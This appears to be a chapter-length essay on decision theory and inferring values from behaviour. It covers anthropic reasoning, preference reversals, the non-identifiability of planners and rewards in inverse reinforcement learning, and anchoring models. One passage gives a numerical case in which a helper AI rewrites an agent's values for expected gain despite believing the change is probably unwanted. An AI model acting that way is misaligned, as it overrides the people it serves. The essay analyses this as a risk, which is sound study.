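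One proposal for replacing indexical preferences is to take the utility function the agent would have if it were each candidate for "me" and add these functions together. In the copying example, giving the chooser 1 unit scores 1 + 0 = 1, and giving the other copy 2 units scores 0 + 2 = 2. The summed function refers only to what happens in the world, so every copy can share it. UDT needs a function of this kind. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) says that UDT "solves" the inconsistency only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, although humans seem to have them.

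The objection is that the sum replaces selfishness with something else. A copy that adopts it would accept 10 units of pain to spare another copy 11, and a selfish person might well say she didn't want this. She has a reason to accept the trade before she knows which copy she will be, but once she knows that the pain would be hers, she would want to count only the copies in her own situation. She can also commit to a function that does this, and will be consistent from then on. Both functions come from the same wish, but she knows more when she fixes the second.

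Adding is also only one way to combine the candidates. Averaging gives the same ranking as long as the number of candidates stays the same, but the two methods differ when the agent's choice has to cover one world with a single copy and another with two.

### How a rule for beliefs can look like a preference

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. A halfer then gives tails a probability of 1/2, and a thirder gives it 2/3.

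Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what Beauty should do without first settling what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers a policy of buying at price x. On tails she will buy twice, and on heads once. If the money from both awakenings goes to the same cause, or if she adds up the welfare of her copies, the policy is worth

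1/2 × 2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she wants to buy at any price below 2/3. If she averages over the copies instead, two gains of 1 − x count as one, and the policy is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x.

She then wants to buy only at prices below 1/2. In both cases, Sunday's Beauty changes her decision procedure so that her later copies follow the policy. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* makes these choices without rewriting its procedure. It uses the ordinary probability of each world, takes into account that identical copies decide alike, and doesn't need to assign a probability to today being Monday.

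The adder therefore buys like a thirder, and the averager buys like a halfer. An observer who knows only the highest price Beauty will pay can explain that price in several ways.

| Credence in tails on waking | Decision theory and what Beauty counts | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT, this purchase only | £0.50 |
| 2/3 | CDT, this purchase only | £0.67 |
| 1/2 | EDT, both purchases added | £0.67 |
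| 2/3 | EDT, both purchases added | £0.80 |
| Not needed | Anthropic decision theory, payoffs averaged | £0.50 |
| Not needed | Anthropic decision theory, payoffs added | £0.67 |

A rule for beliefs can become a preference if Beauty rewrites herself while she is awake. Suppose she is a halfer who follows CDT, wants as much money as possible in her bank account, and knows that the drug will also undo any rewrite. She gives probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two awakenings on tails, so she writes a program that pays up to 50p. If the program has no beliefs about what day it is, it must get the same result by giving each payoff on tails half its normal weight. To an observer, the program then seems to care about the average payoff per awakening, even though Beauty only wanted money when she wrote it.

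If the same Beauty had rewritten herself on Sunday, she would have written a program that pays up to 67p. At 60p, for example, buying earns her 10p on average. As with the discount curve, the successor's apparent preference depends on when the rewrite happened.

To find out whether Beauty really cares about the average, we can ask her on Sunday to choose between waking once and receiving £1, and waking twice and receiving 60p each time. No coin is involved, so her choice doesn't depend on where she thinks she is. An averager prefers the £1, while someone who wants money prefers the £1.20 total. If she chooses the £1.20 but won't pay more than 50p for the coupon when she wakes, her low price comes from how she reasons.

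Changing the number of bystanders is a less useful test, because bystanders can raise a halfer's highest price by exactly as much as an averager's. If an averager also cares about n people who have no part in the bet, Armstrong's formulas for her gains and losses give a highest price of 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 50p with no bystanders, about 57p with one, and close to 67p with a hundred. Halfers treat themselves as a random member of some *reference class* of observers. If that class includes n people besides the Beauties, the same expression gives their probability of tails, and so their highest price.

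Preferences about copies can also look like strange beliefs about the world. Armstrong imagines two independent, equally likely events, one of which would ensure humanity's survival. An agent that cares about average welfare prefers a coupon that pays £1 if the other event happens, because £1 adds less to the average in a larger population. If each event has probability 1/2 and survival would double the total number of humans, the agent values that coupon 50% more than one that pays £1 if humanity survives. It therefore appears to expect extinction, even though it thinks survival and extinction are equally likely.

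An agent that adds up the welfare of all its counterparts can appear just as odd. Suppose physicists can't determine whether the universe contains one philosopher of a certain kind or a trillion trillion of them. A philosopher who adds in this way will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. He can do so without being sure that it is real, because a winning bet there would pay out to each of the trillion trillion philosophers.

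Averaging is a poor account of ordinary selfishness. Suppose someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one person the opposite. You hear "heads" and can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads. The obvious maximum price to pay is 99 cents. But if your selfishness consists in averaging over everyone who might be you, you count only the people who heard "heads". At a price of x, they gain an average of $1 − x if the coin landed heads, and the one person who heard "heads" loses x if it landed tails, so you will pay at most 50 cents. Adding up the gains and losses instead gives 99 cents, because 99 people gain on heads and only one loses on tails. An agent that averaged would ignore nearly all evidence, and few people behave like that.

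Selfishness can have more than one meaning. Armstrong names the possible Beauties Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, either of whom might be the only one to exist on heads. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own physical continuation, a loss to Snow White on heads doesn't matter to her, and she will pay up to 2/3. If she cares on heads about whoever is psychologically identical to her, but on tails only about herself, she will pay up to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

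Dai's 2023 post lists this as an open problem. In UDT, different approaches to anthropic reasoning become different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences would come from. For the Beauty who wanted money, the averaging came from her beliefs, and the choice between £1 and £1.20 would show this. If an agent prefers the single £1 and chooses the same way in other cases involving different numbers of people, we have good reason to think it cares about the average.

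### Whether the leftover is a mistake

One argument for treating these reversals as mistakes is that they leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Armstrong notes that outsiders may exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably, by selling it something now that it will sell back for less later. On day 0, for example, S would pay to exchange the 10 for the 15, and on day 10 it would pay to change back. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post compares selfish copies with hyperbolic discounting, because in both cases versions of one agent disagree about values. The commenter thinks a rational agent should settle such disagreements by negotiation and become fully coherent.

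Before the copying, S gains by agreeing to this. But the copy that gets to choose gains nothing by negotiating unless it already cares about the other copy or has bound itself to the agreement. The need to avoid exploitation also doesn't determine which version of S should give way, because S would be equally safe from exploitation whether it fixed its weights on day 0 or on day 10.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires consistency over time. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of "time-slice rationality", which treats a person at different times as different decision-makers. S on day 10 would then be no more irrational for overruling S on day 0 than one person is for disagreeing with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* takes an intermediate position, on which reversals are a problem for an agent with large, continuing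 concerns that its choices serve badly, but an agent may be so fragmented over time that it has no such concerns. To apply this to S, we need to know whether it has an aim on both days that the reversal harms, and we can't learn that from the discount curve alone.

Dai's 2011 post points out that an AI and a human might deal with the leftover preference differently. An AI that judges its decision theory by that same theory will freeze the values it has when it rewrites itself. A human might decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and try to restore the earlier ones. If she cared about everyone before her first observation, restoring the values she had then would mean she is no longer selfish.

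Rewinding a discount curve has an equally large effect. Suppose a 30-year-old with S's curve moves its starting point back to her birth. She will now wait a year for a reward about 3% larger. Before the change, she would have wanted one 366 times as large. She may be glad to lose her impatience, but she could also object that the change has removed something she cared about. Dai doesn't decide between freezing and rewinding, and mentions a third possibility, that people might value keeping an "irrational" decision theory because the alternatives are too alien.

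The case for removing a leftover preference is strongest when the preference rests on a false belief. One commenter on the 2011 post suggests that human selfishness might be an example, if people implicitly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Correcting that assumption would then make them more altruistic without changing their values. But the commenter thinks that even with detailed knowledge of the brain, we would need a moral judgement to decide which findings count as evidence of a selfish value and which of a false belief.

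The bank guarantee is a similar test for S. If S stops discounting when both payments are certain, its impatience was a judgement about risk, and a successor that still discounts has a distorted preference. If S keeps discounting, an observer can describe its values most accurately by keeping the delay in the rule. The rule "S gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay)" predicts what S will choose on any day and what successor it will build, while the weights 1/11 and 1/12 predict only what the successor built on day 0 will do.

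Someone who wants to help S still has to decide whether to hold it to its plan on day 10. Strotz thought there was no neutral answer, because a person over time is like a series of different people. He compared the problem to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn, eldest first, each knowing that he will be the next to die and that his successor will have different favourites. His practical suggestion was to let people bind themselves if the commitment begins a couple of years away, since nobody is better placed than Mr Smith to weigh the Mr Smith of 1960 against the Mr Smith of 1970. The day-0 plan fits this reasoning fairly well, because both rewards are still some way off. On day 10, S would be choosing between an immediate reward and a later one.

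## Inferring values from behaviour alone

An observer can work out S's discount curve from its choices only by assuming that S always takes the reward it gives the most weight at the time. Without that assumption, the same choices would also fit an agent that wants something else and pursues it badly. All the tests described so far depend on a similar assumption.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. It looks for the reward function behind a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward. Most algorithms assume either that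 the agent acts optimally or that it is "noisily" optimal, taking better actions more often than worse ones. Engineers often use IRL to make a machine copy an expert, and a wrong reward function does no harm there if the machine performs well, but finding out what the agent is pursuing requires the right reward function.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where we don't know the behavioural model either. It describes an agent as a *planner* applied to a reward function. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains everything about how the agent decides, including its biases and mistakes. For S, the reward is dollars and the planner is CDT together with S's beliefs. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with a policy if the planner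 returns that policy when given that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, which already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. It can therefore predict every action and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For example, one possible planner returns S's policy whatever reward it is given. With this planner, S's behaviour is compatible with wanting dollars, paperclips or the destruction of all dollars. The trivial utility function showed only that *some* preference fits any policy, but when the planner is also unknown, every preference does.

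The planner that ignores its reward is an odd one, but less odd planners cause the same trouble. Suppose S has a plain choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000 and takes the million. Earlier, this counted as good evidence against a general preference for small sums. Two opposite rewards fit it equally well:

| Planner | Reward for the million | Reward for the thousand | S takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | the million |
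| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | the million |

Offering S other sums doesn't help us tell whether it likes money, because an agent that hates money and always picks what it likes least will also take the larger sum every time.

Noisy choices don't help either. Under the Boltzmann model, the most common model of noisy choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β is a positive number that measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is 1 and the rewards are 1 and −1, S takes the million with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88% of the time. The probability is the same if β is −1 and the rewards are −1 and 1, because it depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward. The usual requirement that β is positive is therefore an assumption about the agent that no number of choices could confirm.

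The opposite description can sound normal. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost, and nobody thinks such a program wants high costs and fails to get them. But a helper that tries to increase the second part of every pair would give S the $1,000.

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning pair. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. For a human Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would then be relying on a great many things we already assume about people. (Her method of estimating Bob's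 hand might also give her away, but that is evidence from inside the agent.)

### How much a wrong guess can cost

*Regret* is the difference between the most reward a policy could have earned and what it did earn. Suppose a helper has to choose one of the two sums for S and doesn't know which reward in the table is correct. If it simply picks one, it may get −1 when it could have had 1, a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 whichever reward in the table is correct, so its regret is 1.

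Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment, so it cannot guarantee less. Tom Everitt and others proved this theorem in 2017 for an agent whose reward signal may be corrupted, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a helper who knows nothing about the planner. Their paper was published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, where one reviewer thought applying the theorem this way added little to Everitt's result and advised them to emphasise their points about simplicity.

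### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists have the same problem with any data, since infinitely many theories fit it, and they usually respond by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simplicity doesn't work for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and compare a reasonable pair with several "degenerate" ones.

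| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | CDT | Dollars | S wants more money |
| Negated | CDT, but picking the act with the lowest expected reward | Minus dollars | S wants less money |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what S's policy says, otherwise 0 | S wants to do exactly what it does |
| Indifferent | Returns S's policy whatever the reward | Always 0 | S wants nothing |

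The greedy pair also has a negated version, in which the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and S gets −1 for following its policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the greedy and indifferent pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, meaning the one with the shortest program. Running that pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a greedy pair ("reward 1 for doing this") or an indifferent one ("do this regardless"). If those lines take 20 bits, neither pair is more than 20 bits longer than the simplest one. The negated pair needs only two minus signs. Adding running time to the measure doesn't rule these pairs out, since the indifferent planner only runs the policy once.

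But 20 bits can matter a lot, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, it would still be about a million times more probable than a pair 20 bits longer. To conclude that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, we must also show that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and label it a conjecture.

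Their main reason is that a reasonable pair contains detailed information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods when they had just been reminded of them, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this error for each product and each person. The greedy and indifferent pairs contain no such information, because they imply that nobody makes mistakes. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as a typical example of a simple explanation.

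They also argue that knowing the policy doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices in Allais's lotteries are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether S's answer of "both" is a mistake. Both sides know the same policy, so at least one is using information that isn't in it.

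The NeurIPS reviewer who wanted more about simplicity found the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and poorly justified, but expected the central claim to hold. After reading the reply, the reviewer found the explanation convincing.

### The comparison with physics

One objection is that this argument would also show that simplicity is useless in physics. A physicist explains events by laws applied to initial conditions, much as we explain a policy by a planner applied to a reward. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as an empty void as the initial conditions and a law that simply lists everything that happens. Yet few people conclude that physicists can't use Occam's razor.

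According to this objection, the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour. It would certainly be long, but so is anything that reproduces a human being, and what matters is whether something shorter exists. If nothing does, the programs for the degenerate pairs have to contain the reasonable pair to produce the policy, which makes them slightly longer. People have failed for centuries to find a simple theory of human rationality, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because physics isn't finished yet either.

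Neither side has a proof, but a defender of the conjecture can reply by analogy with compressed files. A file that unpacks into two detailed pictures has to be larger than a file that unpacks into one, unless the second picture can easily be worked out from the first. Here the policy is the first picture, and the record of which actions are mistakes is the second. The objector will say this assumes what it has to prove, because if a planner and a reward really do generate the behaviour, including the second picture adds almost nothing to the size of the file.

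The comparison with physics is weaker in another respect. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, considers two theories of gravity that make exactly the same predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter, since a physicist can use either to make predictions. It does matter to a helper choosing between "S wants dollars" and "S wants to lose dollars", because the two descriptions predict the same choices but call for opposite help. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and not only to predict what they will do.

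Another suggestion is to use what people say about themselves as well as what they choose, but this helps only if we assume that they are sincere and know themselves fairly well. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now" seems to tell us which part of her behaviour is a mistake. But saying this is also behaviour, so it is already part of her policy, and the indifferent planner produces it just as it produces her not exercising.

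The objection does show that simplicity could pick out the right pair for some agents. This seems most likely for an agent like S, if a programmer wrote a CDT routine and a separate function that counts dollars, because the shortest account of what S does may then consist of those two parts. It seems less likely for people, since a brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. Even when the shortest program has two parts, someone still has to say which to satisfy and which to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that settle this question *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, since we constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree.

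### Whether the choice of a successor settles it

Self-modification may not solve this problem, even though S's choice of what to become looks like more direct evidence of what it wants. S may be confused on the morning of the game, but it makes that choice in the evening.

The difficulty is that "supply this new program" is one of S's outputs. It is the evening row of S's table, and any compatible pair of planner and reward must produce it along with the other rows. Suppose S pays $500,000 in the evening for a program that takes one box, which leaves it $479,000 better off on average than if it had kept its code. S may want money. It may instead want to lose money but always choose the worst option by its own standards, including the worst successor. Or it may want nothing and have a planner that buys this program whatever the reward. Watching S write a hundred successors would only add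 rows that all three descriptions also fit.

An agent's choice of successor becomes useful evidence of its values if we assume that agents rewrite themselves more carefully than they act. In terms of planners, we allow S's ordinary choices to be mistaken but require its choice of program to be close to the best available by its own reward. If S wanted to lose money, its choice of program would be a very large mistake, which our assumption rules out. So we can reject that description, and if S would have answered "both" without the edit, we can attribute that answer to its decision procedure. We still can't tell whether S wants the money for itself or for a hospital.

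The assumption has some merit, because a rewrite affects every later choice, so a sensible agent will give it more thought, and because the main decision theories agree about what to do before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. But anyone who relied on it would misread several of the agents described earlier. The CDT agent in retro-blackmail would seem to want to stay open to blackmail, and the hyperbolic discounter would seem patient or impatient depending on the day of its rewrite. If an approximately optimal agent chose a successor that did badly much later, the losses would look intended.

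The assumption is safest when the rewrite happens before anything the agent's decision theory would treat as fixed, and when other evidence suggests that the agent judges its successors by its current utility function.

Behaviour after the rewrite is just as ambiguous. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper discusses people whose behaviour somebody else has overridden, for instance with drugs or coercive brain surgery, and the same reasoning applies to a rewrite. Suppose S pursues money until Monday, and the new program pursues paperclips from then on. S may be rational throughout, with a reward that changed from money to paperclips on Monday. Its reward may still be money, with a planner that since Monday has produced paperclips whatever the reward. Or the planner may have stopped responding to the reward on Monday, and the reward happened to change to paperclips too. The behaviour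 fits all three descriptions. Of the obvious descriptions, it rules out only the one in which S is rational and wants money throughout, since S would then have kept pursuing money after Monday.

This ambiguity is dangerous if the observer can rewrite the agent. Suppose a helper gives 95% probability to a description in which the agent's reward stays the same after a rewrite, and 5% to one in which the reward changes. Leaving the agent alone is worth 10 either way. The helper finds a new reward that is so easy to satisfy that an agent rewritten to pursue it would score 20 on it, while still scoring 9.6 on the old reward. The expected value of rewriting is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 9.6 = 10.12, so a helper that maximises expected reward rewrites the agent, even though it thinks this is probably not what the agent wants.

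### What an assumed planner makes possible

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) accept that they have to assume a planner, and they look for a good one. With a planner assumed, we can infer a good deal about an agent's values from its behaviour, and we can infer more from a noisy agent than from a perfect one.

Suppose an agent values three options at 2, 1 and 0. If it chooses optimally, it always takes the option worth 2, and we never learn how it ranks the other two. If it follows the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1, it takes the three options about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. From these figures we can work out the whole ranking and see that the two gaps between values are equal. If we wrongly believe that β is 0.5, we will infer values of 4, 2 and 0, which rank everything in the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*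 (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that if the Boltzmann model is otherwise correct, the inferred reward function ranks all policies exactly as the true one does, however wrong we are about β.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent plays a game that it wins half the time. It may get 2 units of reward for winning and nothing for losing, or 1 unit for playing whatever the result. A game is worth 1 unit on average in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way. If the agent rewrites itself into a better player that wins 90% of its games, a game is worth 1.8 units in the first case and still 1 in the second, so an agent that cares about winning may now give up other things to play. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee a correct answer in a new environment. Watching the agent in several environments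 can reduce this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity from an unknown planner, because negating both the planner and the reward fits the agent's behaviour equally well in every environment.

Noise is also the wrong model for many mistakes. On day 0, S plans to wait for the 15 units, but on day 10 it takes the 10. If it does this a hundred times, an observer who assumes random errors has to conclude that S is roughly indifferent between the two. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) instead let the observer consider several specific biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this method as inferring from the same behaviour both what the agent wants and whether it discounts hyperbolically or plans only a few steps ahead. Such an observer could explain both of S's choices with one reward, and would expect S to bind itself on day 0 if it could. But the observer can only find biases that its designers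 included in the model.

In an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2020) introduces an attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn people's goals and how they fall short of them at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make learning a planner possible: that the planner is close to noisily rational, so the program can start there and adjust, and that the program can first practise on examples where somebody supplies the right answer. Both assumptions are normative. The first, for instance, places the negated planner far from the program's starting point. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded when they published their experiments in 2019 that learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps has significant practical difficulties.

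### How far a slightly wrong planner misleads

Nobody will ever have an exact model of how a person or an unfamiliar program decides, and there is often no guarantee that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct values.

A small error about an agent's discount factor can cause a large error about its values. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.90 a step and is indifferent about a deal that brings a gain of 9,000 units now and a loss of 10,000 at the next step. An observer who knows the size of the loss but thinks the discount factor is 0.91 will infer that the gain is worth 9,100. If the agent's other options differ by only a unit or two, this error of 100 is larger than everything else the observer has learned about the agent. With a loss of 10 units, the error would have been only 0.1. But the standard models don't limit the size of such rewards, and Skalse and Abate prove that no error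 in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1. For any error, they can find cases where the distance is at least about 0.5, which means that the two functions are barely related.

They prove the same for errors about what the agent's actions lead to. This poses a difficulty for anyone studying agents in Newcomb's problem. An observer who models an EDT agent as a CDT agent makes a large error of this kind, because they give the agent the wrong probabilities for what is in the closed box. The observer can then conclude that the agent likes closed boxes when it wants money.

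Small errors about the behaviour itself can be just as serious. Suppose an agent with a very faint preference for green over red presses green 50.1% of the time, and would press it 49.9% of the time if the preference were reversed. An observer would need about a million presses to tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence. Skalse and Abate's measure counts mistaking one for the other as a complete reversal, because it ignores the strength of preferences. That seems harsh given that the agent hardly cares about the colour, but reasonable if the observer will build something that pursues the inferred colour as hard as it can.

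These are all worst cases, so they don't show that a typical error does much damage. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others (2021), in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of their negative results might not apply if we could rule out certain reward functions beforehand, such as ones with enormous rewards that almost cancel. We would then have to be sure we hadn't ruled out the true one. They also leave open whether the result about discounting holds for hyperbolic discounters like S.

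### What to record

An observer has to make assumptions to infer an agent's values, but can keep records that let others try different ones. For a self-modifying agent, the log should include the date of each rewrite, which is probably the easiest detail to lose, and the dates of any scans, predictions, copies or expected rewards. Without these dates, it would be hard to make sense of a successor written by a hyperbolic discounter or a CDT agent.

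Comparing an agent's behaviour before and after a rewrite is most useful if the agent faces the same situations both times, with the same payoffs and the same predictor. Otherwise a change in behaviour may come from the new environment. It also helps to record what the agent seems to believe about the predictor and how quickly it discounts future rewards, since small mistakes about either can cause large errors in the inferred values.

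The log should also include the options the agent didn't take, and whether it knew about them. Freedman and others (2020) found that an observer who is wrong about which options an agent had can be catastrophically wrong about what it wants. Suppose S answers "keep" in the evening and leaves with $1,000 the next day. If nobody had offered it a one-boxing program and it couldn't write one, we learn very little about its values. But suppose it could have bought one for a dollar, knew what the program would do, and turned it down before the predictor had looked at its code. If we assume that agents rewrite themselves carefully, this is strong evidence that S doesn't simply want money. We can't tell these cases apart if the log records only that S kept its code.

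## Inferring values from internal structure

Even a complete log of S's choices is not enough to determine which planner and reward produced them. An observer who can read S's code has more evidence, because two programs can produce the same choices through different computations.

In a simple example from *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob, either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Armstrong models her as a short program that estimates her chance of winning once from the cards and once from Bob's behaviour, then takes a weighted average. The program calls if the average is above 0.55 and otherwise folds. If the cards suggest a 95% chance, Bob's confidence suggests 10%, and the cards have a weight of 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, so the program calls.

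A second program could instead put the weight of 0.9 on Bob's manner and call if the average is *below* 0.45. Its average is 0.185, so it calls too. The direction of the comparison shows that the first program calls when it predicts a win and the second when it predicts a loss. These two programs would act differently on other hands, but some programs differ internally and still give the same output for every input.

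### A random number and a bottle of wine

People who have just seen a high number tend to name higher prices, an effect that psychologists call *anchoring*. Armstrong's two-part *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* (2018) models it with an agent, H, that sees an object X and a random whole number n from 0 to 99, and then names the most it would pay:

H(n, X) = ¾ × V(X) + ¼ × n

V(X), H's valuation of the object, is the average of the outputs of three subroutines and does not depend on n. Need measures how much H needs the object, Emo measures how H feels on seeing it, and Sim compares it with similar objects. If a bottle of wine scores 20 for Need, 40 for Emo and 30 for Sim, V is $30. H will pay $42.50 for the bottle after seeing the number 80, but only $25 after seeing 10.

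Armstrong describes four ways to wire H that all give the same prices but differ in where the number enters. The table gives one possible set of figures for two of them, with n = 80. Each subroutine keeps three quarters of its usual output, and the number supplies the rest.

| Where the number enters | Need | Emo | Sim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need and Sim | 45 | 30 | 52.5 | $42.50 |
| Emo | 15 | 90 | 22.5 | $42.50 |

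If the number enters Need and Sim, Armstrong counts its effect as an error, because a random number has no bearing on how much H needs the wine or what similar bottles are worth. It is harder to say this if the number enters Emo. A scream would affect how someone feels, and perhaps a number can too. Anyone who thinks people enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard would expect to find this wiring. (A commenter asked whether Emo would then be H's true utility function. The reply was that Emo only represents short-term feelings.)

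To infer from the wiring that H has made an error, we have to assume that an input is noise if it is irrelevant to what the subroutine tracks, and this rule isn't in H's code. Armstrong accepts that the rule is a normative assumption, though he hopes a fairly light one, and that the argument about planners and rewards still applies. We have only replaced the planners with a larger set of algorithms, several of which may correspond to the same planner.

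We also have to know which subroutine is Sim. Its name in the code isn't enough, since swapping the names of Sim and Emo shouldn't change our conclusion. Armstrong would label each part by what it does in other circumstances. Sim, for example, always looks up memories of similar objects.

Even if we agree that the number is noise, we still have to decide what the wine is worth to H. If we delete the number's contribution, H pays $22.50, the same as if it had seen a zero. If we replace the number with its average of 49.5, H pays about $34.88. To get back to $30, we must delete the number's contribution and restore the three subroutines to their full weight.

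### Whether the difference shows in behaviour

One commenter doubted that we need to examine an agent's internal structure to infer its values. The commenter thought that in practice we could always tell the four versions apart by varying their inputs, and that they seem to have different values only because we expect them to behave differently in some situation. If a difference never showed up in their behavior, the commenter saw no obvious reason to care about it.

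This is true of many agents. Suppose H also uses Sim to guess what bottles cost in shops. If the number enters Sim, H will guess too high after seeing 80, and if it enters Emo, the guess will be normal. But this experiment works only because H uses Sim for a second task. If H can only name the most it would pay, both wirings will give the same answer to every input.

The reply in the comments was that H is easy to test because its algorithm is so clean, and that a few almost irrelevant cross-connections would make testing much harder. Armstrong wanted to use brain structure and scans as well as behaviour. He allowed that behaviour might be enough for a superintelligent AI that could examine every counterfactual universe, but thought real AIs would learn more from both. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) offers some support for this. It assumes that an AI acts on a well-specified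 causal model of the world, and derives bounds on what can be inferred from the AI's behaviour about its choices in new environments.

Code can also help an observer choose an experiment. Someone who has seen the number enter Sim knows to ask H about shop prices. The answer still needs interpreting, as Armstrong points out in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice's confessions to her closest friends might show whether she wants the money or Bob, but we understand confessions using a detailed model of people that we share with others, and we can't assume that this model fits S.

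### What the agent expects of itself

The second part of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* lets H make long-term plans, which requires it to predict its own later choices. H predicts what it will pay for the wine without accounting for the number it sees. The prediction is wrong, because H will pay $42.50 if it sees 80. Armstrong suggests that we might still accept the prediction as a correct account of H's values and dismiss the number's effect as a bias. If H expects to pay $30, we can also infer how much it values the wine.

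However, H may have left the number out because it never noticed the effect. People leave out many influences they would endorse. Someone who expects to leave a party at ten may stay until two because she is enjoying the company, and her bad prediction doesn't make the enjoyment a bias.

Armstrong then gives H an extra action that stops its future self from seeing the number. H doesn't always know about the number's effect, but whenever it does, it blocks the number. This is better evidence, since H is acting against an influence that it knows about. H might still enjoy the effect but be unable to afford it. We could test this by offering H the same action when it won't have to pay the price it names. If H was only worried about money, it won't block the number.

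Blocking is another of H's outputs, so the degenerate planner-reward pairs fit it as well as they fit H's other outputs. Armstrong gives it special weight because H has its own model of which tendencies are values and which are biases. He proposes defining H's reward as the reward H models itself as having.

A commenter objected that people change their minds about whether a drive is a value or a bias. A philosopher who uses heroin may go back and forth over whether the drug satisfies their preferences, although the experience stays the same, and may never know when they have finished thinking about it. For some drives, there may be no fact of the matter. Armstrong agreed that the question is indeterminate in principle, but thought we can make good judgements in practice.

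An agent may also be wrong about what it would do without some influence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on the language models GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers with and without the person's race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average difference was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. When they asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing these details, the average difference from its actual answers without them rose to 9.24.

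Christian and Mazor got better results by showing the models how a copy of themselves had answered without the details. The models mostly adopted the copy's answer, but in a minority of cases a model overrode it, which Christian and Mazor treat as knowing bias. We could do the same with H by running a copy that uses V alone and showing H the copy's price. If H still gives $42.50, that is some evidence that it endorses the number's influence.

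### Self-models in an agent that can rewrite itself

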